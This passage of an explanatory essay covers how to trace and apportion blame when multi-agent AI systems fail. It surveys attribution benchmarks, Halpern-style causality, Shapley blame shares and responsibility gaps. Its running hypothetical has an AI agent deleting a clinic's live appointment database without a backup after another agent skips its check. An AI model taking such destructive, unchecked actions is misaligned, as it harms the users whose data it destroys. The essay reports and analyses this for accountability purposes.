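| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
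| One model, whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

EMFA is far better than chance, but identifies the wrong step in two thirds of the hand-built system's logs and half of the others. Its lead over CHIEF is also small. The difference of 3.45 percentage points on the hand-built system amounts to only two of 58 logs.

The figures for naming the right agent look better partly because that test is easier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in one run, and that a method gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picked the wrong action. Knowing only that B was at fault would be little help to Planwright's engineers if B had handled 40 stores and they needed to know which check it skipped.

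EMFA ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Liao and colleagues also tried it with three newer models with downloadable weights, and all did worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, found the right step in 24.6 per cent of the hand-built system's logs and 40.5 per cent of the others. The team may have fitted its instructions to GPT-4o, so newer models are not necessarily worse at tracing in general.

### What a fuller trace adds

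The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 logs and concluded that in at least 21 per cent of them, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. In April 2026 they published a benchmark with complete traces of 220 failures from Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent, which edits software.

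With the complete trace, two ways of using a language model found the right step in 28 and 30 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell to 18 and 19 per cent without the inputs, and to 16 and 17 per cent when the description of the system and its agents was also removed. Finding the right agent depended less on the full trace. The better method was right in 66 per cent of cases with the complete trace and 54 per cent with only the outputs.

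This is a good reason for the clinic to insist on recording inputs, even though OpenTelemetry makes this optional. Chen and colleagues argue that the agents' reasoning text, which Who&When partly includes, is no substitute for a record of the information each agent had when it acted.

Early mistakes are especially hard to trace in some systems. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found the right step in 52 per cent of cases when the failure came in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it came in the first third. A bad decision about how to split a task may have no visible effect until much later, as with the orchestrator's split at the clinic, where nothing went visibly wrong until C deleted the database. Planners and orchestrators caused 18 to 29 per cent of the failures across the three systems.

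Even with complete traces, people do not always agree on which agent or step caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues' experts labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Can newer methods be trusted?

Models trained specifically for tracing now score much higher. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) built one called *ASCon*. On another benchmark, it found the right agent in 81.0 per cent of cases and the right step in 63.3 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model without this training, scored 54.3 and 32.7 per cent.

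High scores can be misleading, however, because a trained model may learn how researchers created the failures. In 310 of the 311 game runs that Xu and Gao examined, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error because of how the benchmark's makers had inserted it. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs found the faulty step almost every time, but accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when they filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Xu and Gao did not test *ASCon*, but anyone who wants to use a trained tracer in a dispute should first test it on naturally occurring failures.

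The labels can also make a benchmark too easy. Most of the failures in Naagarajan and Streif's collection were omissions, where the agent gave up too early. No single action ruins such a run, so they labelled the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was therefore correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those, choosing the last step did little better than chance.

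Some labels come from language models. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the decisive step in 1,496 failed runs. At least two of the models agreed on the step in 1,112 runs, and people decided the other 384.

### Testing a correction by replaying the run

EMFA uses a language model to judge from the log whether correcting a step would have worked, without making the correction and running the agents again. The experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgment.

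Canale and Soulis (2026) tested proposed corrections by carrying them out. For *ReplayRCA*, they collected 62 failures by small agents that issued refunds and handled product recalls in the simulated office of an online shop. They asked 13 language models to read each failed run, choose one step, and propose one action to replace it. Five times for each proposal, a program restored the office to its exact state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue.

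An agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7 per cent of the attempts succeeded. They therefore also repeated the original action at each step a model had chosen, and counted only the improvement over that baseline. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest of the 13 models, 32.3 points, although it ran below its highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired, and Canale and Soulis note that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

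Current models can often find a correction that works, but it may not be at the step where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either reading the policy or entering the right amount would repair the run. On average, two models given the same failure chose the same step only 62 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Luna, asked twice about each failure, chose the same step in 74 per cent of cases. An investigator should therefore ask more than once and treat the answers as possibilities to examine.

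A replay also has to use the right agents, because the best correction depends on which agent carries out the rest of the run. Liao and Liang (2026) show this in *Repairs for Whom?*, which studcies failures by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a game of household tasks. Corrections chosen by testing on the larger Qwen2.5-14B helped the small model by 25 percentage points less than those chosen by testing on the small model itself. In one run, the same action helped the small model most at the first step and the larger one most at step 20. Testing on an updated version of the same agent can be even less reliable. After one round of further training on successful corrections, corrections chosen using the new versions were 55 to 60 points worse for the old version than those chosen using the old version itself.

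Planwright would therefore need to keep the exact versions of the agents that ran that day. If it replaced C with a more careful version the next morning, a replay of the run might make A's wrong mark look harmless, because the new C would not delete a store without a backup. The clinic would also need a copy of its storage from before the deletion, which it does not have. It could fill a test database with made-up appointments, but Storesift could object that its subagent might have marked the real database differently.

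### Harms and people that the search leaves out

All these benchmarks measure failed tasks. In Who&When, an agent fails to answer a question, but nobody loses anything. At the clinic, the agents caused harm while completing the task. EMFA derives its criteria for success only from the user's request, which here was to cut costs by 30 per cent. It would find that the run met this requirement, so it would have no failure to trace. Somebody would have to add a requirement to preserve the appointments. Nobody has measured how accurately EMFA traces harms of this kind.

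The search also leaves out people and companies. By definition, one of the agents makes the decisive error, so in the clinic's case the search can identify only the orchestrator, A, B or C. It cannot identify the administrator who approved the list, the person who gave C permission to delete live data, or the engineers at Planwright who let C start without a result from B. Chen and colleagues' traces include the system's design and configuration, so a reader could discover some of these decisions, but the label still identifies only a single component of the system. Measuring how much each participant contributed requires a separate calculation.

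For every step that might have been decisive, the clinic should therefore look up who supplied the agent, who wrote its instructions, and who granted its permissions. For A's wrong mark, this leads to Storesift. For the deletion, it leads to Planwright, which built C, and to whoever gave C access to the live database. If the trace has no entry for authority, the clinic may never find out who granted that access.

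## Working out how much each agent contributed to the harm

The search for a decisive error identifies one step by one agent, but the clinic's loss depended on at least four acts. To find out how much each act mattered, an investigator can describe the accident as a set of equations, use them to identify the causes, and then calculate a number for each agent's contribution.

### What counts as a cause

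A structural equation states how one fact depends on others, including what would have happened if those others had been different. For the clinic, let *mark* be 1 if A wrongly marked the appointment database and 0 if it did not. In the same way, *skip* stands for B's skipped check, *approve* for the administrator's approval, *delete* for C's deletion, and *loss* for the loss of the appointments. If a proper check would have stopped the deletion, then

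*loss* = *mark* ∧ *skip* ∧ *approve* ∧ *delete*

where ∧ means "and". Changing any of the four from 1 to 0 changes *loss* to 0. Lawyers call this the but-for test: but for A's mark, for example, the clinic would still have its data. Parker and colleagues use essentially the same test for passive responsibility.

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have done the same damage. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw seems to be the cause, but without it, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

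Halpern's definition deals with such cases. Let *M* be the equations and *u* the background facts. A set of facts *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: *X* = *x* and φ both happened.
- AC2: φ would not have happened if *X* had taken some other values *x*′ while a set *W* of other variables (possibly empty) kept their actual values *w*. In symbols, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
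- AC3: no smaller part of *X* meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant facts. Without it, A's mark together with an email the receptionist sent that morning would also count as a cause of the loss.

AC2 gives the right answer about the bottle if the model has separate variables for throwing a rock and hitting the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock would have hit the bottle whatever he did. Likewise, if C and another agent had both sent the delete command and C's had arrived first, C's command would be the cause of the loss.

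Halpern knows of no way to prove that a definition of cause is correct, and defends this one by the answers it gives in examples of this kind.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Some causes seem to matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won by 6 votes to 5 with one won by 11 to 0. In the close election, any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result by switching. In the 11-to-0 election, six voters would have had to switch.

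They measure this difference with a degree of responsibility. In the version that fits Halpern's definition, an act's degree is 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of variables in *X* plus the number in *W*. If the act belongs to several causes, we use the smallest *k*, and if it belongs to none, its degree is 0. Each winning voter has degree 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the other. Suzy has degree 1/2, because we have to change one variable and hold another fixed, and Billy has degree 0.

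At the clinic, each of the four acts passes the but-for test alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees add up to 4, so they are not shares of a total. A degree of 1 means only that the outcome would not have happened without the act, which can be true of many acts at once. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Now suppose that an agent from another supplier had also wrongly marked the database, and that either mark alone was enough to put it on the list. Correcting only one mark would not have changed the outcome, so the two marks together form the cause and each has degree 1/2. B, the administrator and C still have degree 1. A's degree has halved because another agent made the same mistake, although A did nothing differently. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law sometimes does not allow this kind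 of reduction in a defendant's responsibility.

An example from Halpern shows even more plainly that an agent's degree of responsibility depends on what others do. One company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. The smaller polluter's degree of responsibility changes with the amount needed to kill the fish, even though it dumps the same amount each time. If it takes 120 kilograms, both companies have degree 1. If it takes 80, the smaller polluter has degree 0, because the larger one's waste would have killed the fish on its own. If it takes 50, either company's waste would have been enough, and each has degree 1/2.

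These calculations assume that we know what happened. If we don't, we can multiply an agent's degree of responsibility in each possible situation by that situation's probability and add up the results. Chockler and Halpern call this expected value the degree of blame. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and no marksman knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

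The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities we use. A doctor might give a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if we use the doctor's own beliefs, but it would be high if we used the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern leave it to a court to decide which beliefs matter.

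Suppose the list on the screen suggested to the clinic's administrator a 2 per cent chance that approving it would destroy live data. The administrator's degree of blame is then 0.02. If the list had shown that B had returned no result, a careful administrator might have put the chance at 40 per cent, and the degree of blame for approving it would have been 0.4. Planwright's design of the approval screen therefore affects how much the administrator is to blame under this definition.

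Neither number measures moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what people intended and what else they could have done.

### Turning a team plan into equations

Somebody has to write the equations, and an investigator who does so after an accident may be tempted to write them to suit a conclusion. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, derive them from the plan instead. For each task *t* assigned to an agent *a*, their model has three main variables:

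- *en*(*t*) is 1 if the task is enabled, meaning that everything it needs is in place.
- *in*ₐ(*t*) is 1 if the agent intends to do the task.
- *pf*(*t*) is 1 if the agent performs the task.

Agent *a* performs task *t* if the task is enabled and the agent intends to do it, so *pf*(*t*) = *en*(*t*) ∧ *in*ₐ(*t*). A task is enabled if agents have performed the earlier tasks that supply what it needs and no other task has since undone their results. The plan ends with a task called *Finish*, which needs everything in the goal. If *pf*(*Finish*) is 0, the plan has failed.

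An agent may be unable to start because others failed, so the model holds each agent responsible only for its own intentions. If the agent controls *m* of the variables in a cause, its degree of responsibility is *m*/*k*. If there are several causes, the model uses the highest value.

In Alechina and colleagues' example, contractor 1 has to lay cables for traffic signals, and contractor 2 then has to surface the road above them. If the cables are laid but the road isn't surfaced, contractor 2 has a degree of responsibility of 1. A longer version of the plan gives contractor 2 an extra task that must come before the cables, such as digging a trench. Contractor 2 does neither of its tasks, so the cables aren't laid, and no one can observe whether contractor 1 would have laid them if there had been a trench.

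If contractor 1 was willing, the cause consists of contractor 2's two failures. Contractor 1 then has degree 0, and contractor 2 has 2/2 = 1. If contractor 1 was unwilling, the cause has three parts, which gives contractor 1 a degree of 1/3 and contractor 2 a degree of 2/3. With a 25 per cent chance that contractor 1 was unwilling, its degree of blame is

0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/12

and contractor 2's is 11/12. Alechina and colleagues suggest that an investigator may want to presume that agents were willing unless there is evidence against it, in which case contractor 1 has no blame at all.

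With software, this probability may be measurable. If A had never produced a list, B would have had nothing to check, so Planwright could give B several hundred test lists and count how often it skipped the check.

The calculation can be very hard for arbitrary equations. Testing whether a given set of facts is a cause is D^p-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Testing whether an act has a degree of at least 1/*k* is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

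Team plans are easier to analyze because their equations never contain "not". Once the model has recorded whether any task undid another's result, performing one more task can only help the plan. A program can therefore find a cause quickly by starting with all the failures and dropping any that did not need correcting. Finding an agent's degree is still NP-complete if the plan offers several ways to supply what a task needs. For example, if C could accept either a nightly backup or a manual copy, the program might have to compare many combinations of failures. If there is only one way to supply each task's needs, every failure needs correcting, so there is a single cause and the program only has to count the failures.

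Larger problems may require approximation. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for causes, which explores promising alternatives without trying them all.

The program then calculates each agent's degree of responsibility from the causes the search found, as *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) explains.

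### How the modeller's choices change the numbers

A weakness of the *m*/*k* rule is that an agent's degree depends on how finely the orchestrator splits the work. Suppose the clinic's clean-up never finishes because A makes no list and B would not have checked one. The cause has two parts, so each agent has degree 1/2. If the orchestrator had split A's task into listing the stores and noting when anyone last opened them, and A had done neither, the cause would have three parts. A's degree would rise to 2/3 and B's would fall to 1/3, although both agents had left the same work undone. If A's task had been split into nine pieces and A had done none of them, the degrees would be 9/10 and 1/10. Planwright supplies both B and the orchestrator, so it could make its own agent look better by cutting Storesift's work into smaller pieces.

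One remedy is to give the variables weights, which Chockler and Halpern suggest for a different purpose. If each half of A's task counted as half a task, both agents would again score 1/2. Somebody would have to set the weights, preferably before any harm occurred.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, guard against a different kind of manipulation. Under their measures, an agent cannot lower its own degree of responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change to prevent the harm. This removes an incentive to fail more often, but at the clinic the orchestrator decides how many pieces the task is split into.

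Adding a variable can also change the result. Halpern describes a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started on its own. With the simplest equations, the lightning and the match are each half of the cause. If the modeller adds a variable for "the match fell and there was no lightning", the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match no longer counts as part of the cause.

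The same thing can happen at the clinic if two agents wrongly mark the database. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for "only the second agent marked it", which was 0. If we hold that variable at 0 and remove A's mark, the database survives, so A's mark is a cause by itself. AC3 then rules out any larger cause that includes both marks. A's degree stays at 1/2, but the second agent's falls from 1/2 to 0. Halpern considers this a feature, because a modeller would include such a variable only if it mattered whether A was involved. But in a dispute, each supplier would want the variable that clears its own agent.

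A further problem is that AC2 lets us hold an agent's action fixed even when the agent would have acted differently. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote therefore counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have added poison without the antidote.

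Halpern would exclude such abnormal situations. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this is not always enough, and propose a definition that accounts for the information each agent acted on. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for this problem and a related one changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the measure.

The team-plan model also cannot assign responsibility to someone who writes a bad plan. Alechina and colleagues assume that the plan would reach its goal if everyone did their tasks, and that the agents agreed to those tasks. Parker and colleagues note that this limits the model to the failure of a joint plan arranged in advance. The clinic's agents reached the savings target, so under the model nobody is responsible. The same would be true if a plan told C to delete the appointments and C obeyed.

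To include the author, we can go back to the equation for the loss and add a variable, *design*, which is 1 if the plan let C start without a result from B:

*loss* = *design* ∧ *mark* ∧ *skip* ∧ *approve* ∧ *delete*

If the design had forced C to wait for B, the clinic would have kept its data, so the design has degree 1. The other four acts still have degree 1, and the Planwright engineers who allowed this design would too if we added them. Adding a responsible party doesn't lower anyone else's degree, so the measure is useful for finding everyone who could have prevented the loss but not for dividing up the cost.

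### Shares that add up to one

Dividing the cost requires a measure that gives agents shares adding up to a fixed total. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) starts with the group's blame and then divides it among the members. The approach is meant for cases like that of 100 fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. His choice makes almost no difference, but the fishermen together could save the fish.

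To divide the blame, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a standard method for sharing gains or costs within a group. For the clinic, let *v*(*G*) be 1 if the agents in group *G* could have prevented the loss by changing only their own acts, and 0 otherwise. With *n* agents in total, agent *j*'s share is

Σ [(|*G*| − 1)! (*n* − |*G*|)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*G*) − *v*(*G* without *j*)]

where the sum covers every group that includes *j*. In other words, put the agents in a random order and let them correct their acts one at a time. An agent's share is the probability that its correction is the one that saves the data.

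Correcting any one of the four acts at the clinic would have prevented the loss, so the first correction always saves the data and each agent's share is 1/4. If two agents wrongly marked the database, there are five agents and 120 possible orders of correction. Correcting one agent's mark saves the data only if the other marker is corrected first and this agent second, which happens in six of the orders. Each marker's share is therefore 1/20, and B, the administrator and C have 3/10 each.

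Friedenberg and Halpern show that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's blame (efficiency), renaming the agents must not matter (symmetry), and an agent that contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another must have at least as large a share in the first (strong monotonicity). They also mention an objection from the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. If the clinic's loss is like that, we have no reason to expect the agents' shares to add up to the group's blame.

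This measure takes account of how hard it would have been to act differently, which the degree of responsibility does not. Friedenberg and Halpern multiply a group's effect on the probability of the outcome by (*N* − *c*)/*N*, where *c* is the extra cost of acting differently and *N* sets how much cost matters. Suppose the administrator could have found the mistake only by spending hours on the list, at a cost of *N*/2, while the agents could have acted correctly at no extra cost. The administrator's share falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and A, B and C have 7/24 each.

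The Shapley value also partly solves the problem with splitting. In the clean-up that never finished, A and B have 1/2 each no matter how many pieces A's task is split into, because A is still one agent. But if the orchestrator gives two pieces to two Storesift agents and both fail, each agent has 1/3, and Storesift's total is 2/3.

Planwright's share also depends on who we count. If we count A, B, C and the administrator, Planwright supplied two of the four, so its total share is 1/2. If we add the orchestrator, its total rises to 3/5. If we count only the three organisations, any of which could have prevented the loss, its share is 1/3. A contract that used Shapley shares to divide compensation would have to state who counts as a party.

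### Rewarding agents for doing better

Friedenberg and Halpern consider only agents that act once, and leave planning to future work. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare measures for agents that act repeatedly. They measure how much worse the agents do on average than they could have done, rather than the effect of a single accident. Three of their measures, besides the Shapley value, are:

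- *Marginal contribution*: how much the agent could have improved the result if the others had not changed.
- *Banzhaf index*: like the Shapley value, but every group of other agents has equal weight.
- *Average participation*: take the improvement that each possible group could have made, divide it equally among the members who can make a difference, and average over all groups.

The table applies these measures to the clinic, counting the loss of the appointments as 1.

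| Measure | One wrong mark: each of four agents | Two wrong marks: each marker | Two wrong marks: each other agent | Total with two wrong marks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Average participation | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

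If two agents both mark the data wrongly, neither is responsible under the marginal contribution measure, because a correct mark from either one alone would not have saved the data. This result is hard to accept, since two suppliers with equally careless agents would each escape blame because of the other's error.

A less obvious fault of the Shapley value is that an agent's blame can rise when it makes a better choice. Suppose C can either trust A's marks or recheck every store, which is slow. The table gives the value of each combination to the clinic.

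| | C trusts A | C rechecks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A is careful | 10 | 4 |
| A is careless | 0 | 3 |

A is in fact careless, so C does better by rechecking. If C trusts A, it could add 3 by switching to rechecking before A changes, but nothing by switching after A becomes careful. Its Shapley blame is the average of the two, 1.5. If C rechecks, it could add nothing by switching to trusting A before A changes, but 6 by switching after A becomes careful. Its blame is then 3, twice as much, even though rechecking was the better choice for the clinic.

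Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no measure can distribute exactly the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to agents who could not have made a difference, and never raise an agent's blame for doing better while the others stay the same. Average participation keeps a weaker version of the last condition by distributing less than the whole loss. In the example, it lowers C's blame from about 2.7 to 1.2 when C starts rechecking. This is a good reason for a company that retrains its agents using such scores to prefer average participation, but the measure is less attractive for patients seeking compensation because it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

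Triantafyllou and colleagues also disagree with averaging over uncertainty. They propose that an agent should never receive more blame merely because the investigator does not know how it behaves. They name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To meet this condition, the investigator calculates the agent's blame for every plausible behaviour and uses the lowest figure. Contractor 1, who may or may not have been willing to lay the cables, would receive no blame instead of 1/12.

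This protects agents from blame for things they may not have done, but it can also reward a supplier for keeping poor records. If Planwright's software failed to log whether B had opened the backups, the lowest plausible figure for B might be zero. The clinic should therefore not give Planwright the benefit of the doubt about anything Planwright could have recorded.

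## Finding out whether anyone could have prevented the harm

Degrees of responsibility depend on how the outcome would have changed if some acts had been different while others stayed the same. A stricter test is whether one party alone could have saved the appointments, whatever everyone else did. A party with that power can't use the others' mistakes as an excuse.

Computer scientists say that an agent has counterfactual responsibility for a harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. They take this idea from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, note that Frankfurt himself constructed examples in which the principle fails. The principle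 also makes the ability to do otherwise only necessary for moral responsibility, while the formal definition treats the power to prevent an outcome as sufficient. The definition therefore identifies who could have stopped a harm, which is only part of deciding who deserves blame.

### Who could have forced a different outcome

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, draw a joint decision as a tree. At each branching point, or node, one or more agents choose an action, and each path ends in the outcome Yes or No. For an agent *a* and an outcome *o*, the set win*ₐ*(*o*) contains every node from which *a* can force *o*. To find this set, we work backwards from the ends of the tree:

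1. Every end point with the outcome *o* is in the set.
2. An earlier node is in the set if *a* has an action there after which every possible next node is in the set.

An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent could have guaranteed that it would not happen.

Their first example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President must give the order, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so nobody can turn both. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because the President could have withheld the order and either officer could have left a key unturned.

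Now suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the President gives no order to strike back. Nobody is responsible for the missing response. The President could not have forced a launch, because an officer might have refused, and the officers never had a choice. The same is true if the President gives the order but only one officer turns a key. The officer who refused was a but-for cause of the missing response, but could not have guaranteed a launch, because the other officer was also free to refuse. Naumov and Tao call an outcome like this a responsibility gap, a term philosophers also use for harms caused by machines that are not moral agents.

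In another example, a university dean can answer a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority in a secret ballot. No committee member is responsible, because the other two could outvote them. The dean is responsible for every outcome, including those the committee chose, because the dean could have decided the opposite instead of handing the question over.

### When somebody is always responsible

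Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a node if the agent can force either outcome, Yes or No, from there. A tree is an *elected dictatorship* if every path through it passes a node with a dictator. Different paths may have different dictators, and no actual election is needed, since earlier choices can determine who gets the power. The dean is a dictator at the first node.

Having a dictator on some paths does not guarantee that someone is responsible on every path. Suppose two senators vote and the Vice President breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the Vice President is a dictator and is responsible for the result. If they agree, nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have forced the opposite result and the Vice President had no say.

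Naumov and Tao prove that when there are only two outcomes and every agent knows everything that has happened so far, a tree has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

An elected dictatorship has no gap because, whatever the outcome, the path to it passed through a node where some agent could have forced the opposite outcome. The converse is harder to prove. Suppose that a tree has no gap, but one of its paths has no dictator.

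1. Somebody is responsible for the outcome of this path, so at some node on it an agent could force an outcome. Take the first such node, and call the agent *a* and the outcome Yes.
2. Since *a* is not a dictator there, *a* cannot force No.
3. Let *a* now play to force Yes. The others can act in such a way that *a* never gains the power to force No. This gives a new path, which ends in Yes.
4. Nobody else could force No along the new path either. If one agent could force Yes and another could force No, both could carry out their strategies at once, and the outcome would have to be Yes and No.
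5. Before the node in step 1, nobody could force anything. So at no point on the new path could anybody have forced No, and nobody is responsible for its outcome. This contradicts the assumption that the tree has no gap.

The theorem fails with three outcomes. Suppose the clinic can delete a store, archive it or leave it alone. The administrator crosses out one option, and the orchestrator picks one of the other two. There is no gap, because the administrator could have prevented any outcome by crossing it out. But at no point can either party force whichever of the three outcomes it chooses.

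### When several parties are responsible at once

Two or more agents can be responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, call this diffusion and study it for agents that take turns and can see all earlier choices. For example, if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

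They prove that any tree of this kind without shared responsibility is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one is a dictator from the start. The proof replaces the tree with the smallest one that leaves each agent's powers unchanged, for instance by merging two consecutive choices by the same agent. If the smallest tree has no shared responsibility, whoever makes the last choice on any path can choose any outcome, so that agent is a dictator at that node.

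The converse is false. In the example, Congress is a dictator from the start, because it can reject a bill outright or pass it and override any veto, but it shares responsibility with the President.

Naumov and Tao consider shared responsibility undesirable in most cases because it can lead to a "circle of blame", in which each party blames another. Mohsen and Naumov treat it as a safeguard. They say an arrangement has *k*-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents. With two-oversight, a second agent had a chance to prevent the harm even if the first was faulty or malicious.

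They prove that if any way of distributing the decisions gives *k*-oversight, then some way of distributing them among just *k* agents does too. A fast algorithm finds it by counting how many avoidable mistakes separate each node from the harm. It assigns the nodes one mistake away to the first agent, those two mistakes away to the second, and so on. The process has to pass through every level to reach the harm, and the agent in charge of each level can always stop it there. At the clinic, two-oversight could mean that one party approves a deletion and another carries it out, and either can refuse. If the same agent did both, the number of steps would be the same, but only one agent could stop the deletion.

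### Three ways of approving a deletion

Planwright could have designed the clinic's approval step in several ways. Suppose for now that everyone knows what each store contains, and that the software always obeys the final decision. The second assumption matters because a veto that worked 999 times in 1,000 could not guarantee preventing the harm, so by this definition its holder would not be responsible. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a method for assigning agents shares of responsibility in such cases.

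The table shows who is responsible under three arrangements. Deleting a store can be the mistake, as with the appointments, but so can keeping one, such as one holding old patient records that the clinic must erase by a legal deadline.

| Arrangement | If the store is gone | If the store remains |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The orchestrator proposes deletions and the administrator can veto them | Both | The administrator after a veto; nobody if the orchestrator proposed nothing |
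| Three reviewing agents vote at once, and the majority decides | Nobody | Nobody |
| One reviewer decides about every store | The reviewer | The reviewer |

Suppose an orchestrator can propose deleting old records and an administrator can veto the proposal. If the records are wrongly deleted, either party could have prevented it, the orchestrator by not proposing the deletion and the administrator by vetoing it. If the orchestrator never proposes the deletion, nobody is responsible for the records being kept. The orchestrator could not have guaranteed their deletion, because the administrator might have vetoed it, and the administrator never had a decision to make.

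Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a graver case of the same kind. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution, because the board could not have guaranteed the governor's support and the governor could not overrule the board. The same is true, with the roles reversed, if the governor decides first and refuses.

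*Vote.* No reviewing agent can force either result, because the other two can outvote it. If the agents vote two to one to delete the appointments, each agent in the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1, but neither could have guaranteed a different result before seeing the other votes. Voting openly and in turn would let one agent guarantee the result only when the first two disagree, because the third then decides. One could also hold any two agents responsible as a group, since together they could have saved the data, but that would spread the responsibility among them again.

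With a single reviewer, the reviewer is always responsible, and nobody else is. This requires that every store reach the reviewer, whether or not anyone proposes deleting it, and that no other agent be able to block the reviewer's order. The drawback is that nobody else can stop the reviewer from making a mistake.

The clinic cannot have the advantages of both the veto and the single reviewer. If one party can guarantee that a needed deletion happens, no other party can at that moment guarantee that the store is kept. The clinic therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. For a live medical database, losing the data is usually worse than keeping old records too long, so I expect most clinics to prefer the veto.

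It can then give a member of staff the separate duty of looking for overdue deletions and explaining any that it missed.

Somebody may also be responsible for the gap itself. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call an agent second-order responsible if nobody is responsible for a harm and the agent could have guaranteed that somebody would be. The orchestrator is second-order responsible for the old records, because proposing their deletion would have left the decision to the administrator. If nobody is responsible for the gap either, there may be a third-order responsible agent, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th order or lower.

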